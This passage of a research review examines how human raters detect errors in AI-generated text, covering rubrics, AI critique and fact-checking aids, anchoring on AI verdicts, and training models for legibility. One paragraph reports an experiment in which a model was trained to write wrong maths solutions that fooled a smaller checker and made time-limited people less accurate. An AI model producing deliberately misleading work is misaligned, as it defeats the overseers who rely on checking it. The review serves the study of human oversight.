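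Combining many judgments magnifies a small advantage in accuracy. The lawyers made an average of 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels in each task. A majority of 17 judgments will be right more than 90 per cent of the time if each judgment is right 66.9 per cent of the time, but less than two-thirds of the time if each is right 54.2 per cent of the time.

About 66 per cent of the lawyers' advantage over chance, or roughly 11 of the 16.9 percentage points, was associated with length. The researchers estimated this by reversing which output was longer in 300 comparisons. Subtracting those points would leave a success rate of about 56 per cent, barely above the rubrics' rate, but this comparison isn't fair because rubric scores may also depend partly on length.

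The experiment also didn't test whether lawyers found false claims. The instructions varied qualities such as depth, precision and nuance, and a lawyer could recognise a deeper analysis without checking any citations. Comparisons rank overall quality quickly but don't record why one output won. A rubric can require a separate judgment on accuracy, so it is more useful when raters notice errors but discount them.

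A form can also discourage people from reporting errors they find. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked an AI-supplied figure as wrong. These participants accepted more wrong figures than the others did, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 per cent against 66). If the main aim is to catch errors, the form could require equal effort to accept or reject a claim, for example by asking for a source in both cases.

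Even a good form can't ensure that raters understand what they are checking. Participants in the same experiment caught 82 per cent of misspelled figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that they had to apply the reporting rules to detect, although every screen showed those rules at the bottom.

### Evidence, explanations and verdicts from AI

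AI can search for errors for raters. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described a model called CriticGPT. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

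Later studies have tested which kinds of help make people more accurate and which mainly persuade them. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people judged whether claims were true. Some saw only the claim, and others also saw Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation or both. Another group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one of why the claim was true and one of why it was false. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict.

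| What people saw with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

People took about one minute per claim with an explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages, and their overall accuracy was almost the same (74 and 73 per cent). But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who saw only the claim. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted sources, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

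ChatGPT was right about 78 per cent of the claims. Based on the figures in the table, overall accuracy is higher with explanations than with passages only if the AI is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. Showing both sides protected people from wrong explanations but took away much of the benefit of right ones. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Jain and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. They built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for a rater working alone. They then tested nine ways of showing the fact-checker's work, using the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

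Of the nine forms of help, only search results with selected quotes raised raters' accuracy significantly, from 67.3 to 73.3 per cent. They helped when the AI's verdict, which raters couldn't see, was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the AI was right (86 per cent), but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Every form of help made raters slower.

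The benefit of evidence disappeared in a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice. Their accuracy without help on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1 per cent, and the quotes no longer improved it. The full display, including the verdict and a confidence score, now lowered it to 70.0 per cent, so a tool that helps new raters can reduce the accuracy of better ones. Practice might not explain all of the improvement in accuracy without help, because some of the weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds.

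The researchers also combined the AI's verdicts, where it was confident, with people's judgments on the other 280 sentences. With majority votes from people who had seen the quotes, this method labelled 91.3 per cent of all sentences correctly, compared with 89.3 per cent when people had no help. But the people who saw quotes had more practice, which may explain the difference. In the later round, the figures were 90.5 per cent with quotes and 90.3 per cent without.

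Dividing the work between people and an AI lets people review only about 15 per cent of the sentences, but nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. The published figures imply that about 167 labels were still wrong in the best result, about 125 of them on sentences no person had reviewed. A project using this approach would also need people to check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts.

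All the raters in these experiments knew which sentence to check. Highlighting possible errors could give raters of long responses the same advantage, if the highlights are right. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, had models mark errors in texts and found that 49.5 per cent of the marks were completely correct, or 56.5 per cent for reasoning models. Newer models may do better, but a rater with five minutes doesn't have time to investigate many false alarms. The rater may also assume that unmarked sentences contain no errors.

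Highlights that point to supporting facts can also create false confidence. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without coloured marks linking the reasoning to facts in the question. The marks made checking about a quarter faster and helped students accept correct answers. But students who saw the marks recognised only about 55 per cent of wrong answers, fewer than those who didn't.

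Some tools save time without a measurable effect on accuracy. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who checked AI answers using a full document, selected passages or support from a language model. The groups took different amounts of time, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly.

### Anchoring on the AI's label

Raters who see an AI's verdict may move towards it without checking it, an effect called anchoring. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors with GPT-4o in a public evaluation of systems that answer questions with citations. The assessors decided whether a cited passage fully, partly or did not support a sentence. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56 per cent of the time when they worked from scratch, and 72 per cent when they could see GPT-4o's label.

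The two conditions covered different topics (22 without the AI's labels and 14 with them), so some of the increase may have come from easier topics. A different mix of labels doesn't explain the increase, because the published percentages imply that kappa rose from about 0.33 to 0.57. Anchoring is a likely reason, but the assessors may also have corrected some of their own mistakes after seeing the AI's label.

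A follow-up partly supports the second explanation. Another person judged 537 cases in which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed, and sided with GPT-4o more often. Among cases the assessors had judged from scratch, this person's label matched GPT-4o's 51 per cent of the time and the assessor's 31 per cent. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors had sometimes overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, a mistake that a second opinion should help with.

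The follow-up covered only disagreements, so it can't show how often assessors adopted a wrong label. If an assessor had copied GPT-4o's mistake, the two labels would have matched and the item would have been left out of the sample. To measure anchoring, the researchers would have to show assessors some deliberately wrong labels and compare their judgments with judgments of the same items made without labels.

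*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, planted errors in the AI's output. Experts caught 44 per cent of them and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the AI's correct judgments. They caught 55 per cent of the errors when the planted score was four points from the right one, and 29 per cent when it was two points away. The experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, so people who miss an AI's mistake don't always adopt it.

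Raters may anchor less on the AI's judgment if they commit to their own before seeing it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which doing this made people less likely to follow bad advice. The project also gets a record of what raters found unaided, but raters have to do the full check before getting any help.

### Shorter and more legible responses

Developers can also train models to write responses that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2024 with school maths problems. They rewarded a model for correct solutions that a smaller model could recognise as correct. As training went on, people working under a time limit judged its solutions more accurately. The researchers also trained the model to write wrong solutions that fooled the smaller model, and people became less accurate at judging those.

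Training a model to write responses that are easy to check helps only if the reward also depends on being right. It may also transfer poorly to factual writing. Readers can check each step of a maths solution on the page, but they can't tell from a clear sentence about the Suez Canal whether its date is right. For factual responses, a direct quote from a source beside each claim might help raters find errors more than clearer prose would.

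Shortening a response leaves fewer claims to check, but it can also remove the reasoning that would expose a mistake. Friedman and colleagues found that people caught the fewest wrong answers when the answers were shortest, but the study included too few problems to show that length was the cause.

Short responses may also leave out things the reader needs. In the clinical study, the doctors' brief answers scored lower than the models' on relevance, whether physicians rated whole answers or individual sentences. On communicating risks, the doctors' answers scored 0.03 out of 1 when physicians rated whole answers, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4 and 0.38 for Llama. But when physicians rated individual sentences, the doctors' answers scored 0.29 and both models' scored 0.31. The short answers may have contained warnings that physicians overlooked or thought inadequate when they rated the whole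 answer.

Another option is to keep the response long but show raters only part of it. Rahbariasl found that people judged relevance faster and at least as well from a paragraph-long excerpt as from the full document. An algorithm picked the excerpts for their relevance to the topic. Excerpts chosen that way would work poorly for finding errors, because an error could be in a paragraph the algorithm left out.

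### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on why raters are missing errors. A project can find out by planting errors in some responses and asking raters about the ones they don't report. The table lists a remedy for each likely cause.

| Why the error gets through | What to try | Evidence so far | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater doesn't read the sentence | Rate sentences one at a time, with time in proportion to length | Higher agreement on correctness, but no test with planted errors | About twice the time for six sentences |
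| The rater can't tell that it's false | Show search results and quotes, or use specialists | Quotes raised accuracy by six points on hard sentences | Slower, and no gain for practised raters |
| The rater trusts a wrong AI verdict | Hide the verdict, or show it only after the rater has judged | Quotes alone did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong | Loses some of the benefit when the AI is right |
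| The rater thinks the error is minor | Score accuracy separately from overall preference | No direct test of how many more errors this records | More questions per response |
| The response leaves out something important | Use a checklist of what it should contain | Rating sentences didn't reliably raise agreement on missing risks | Experts have to write the list |

More time helps with the first two rows, since raters need it to read and to look things up, but it won't help much with the others. For example, a rater who considers a wrong year unimportant will still think so after ten minutes.
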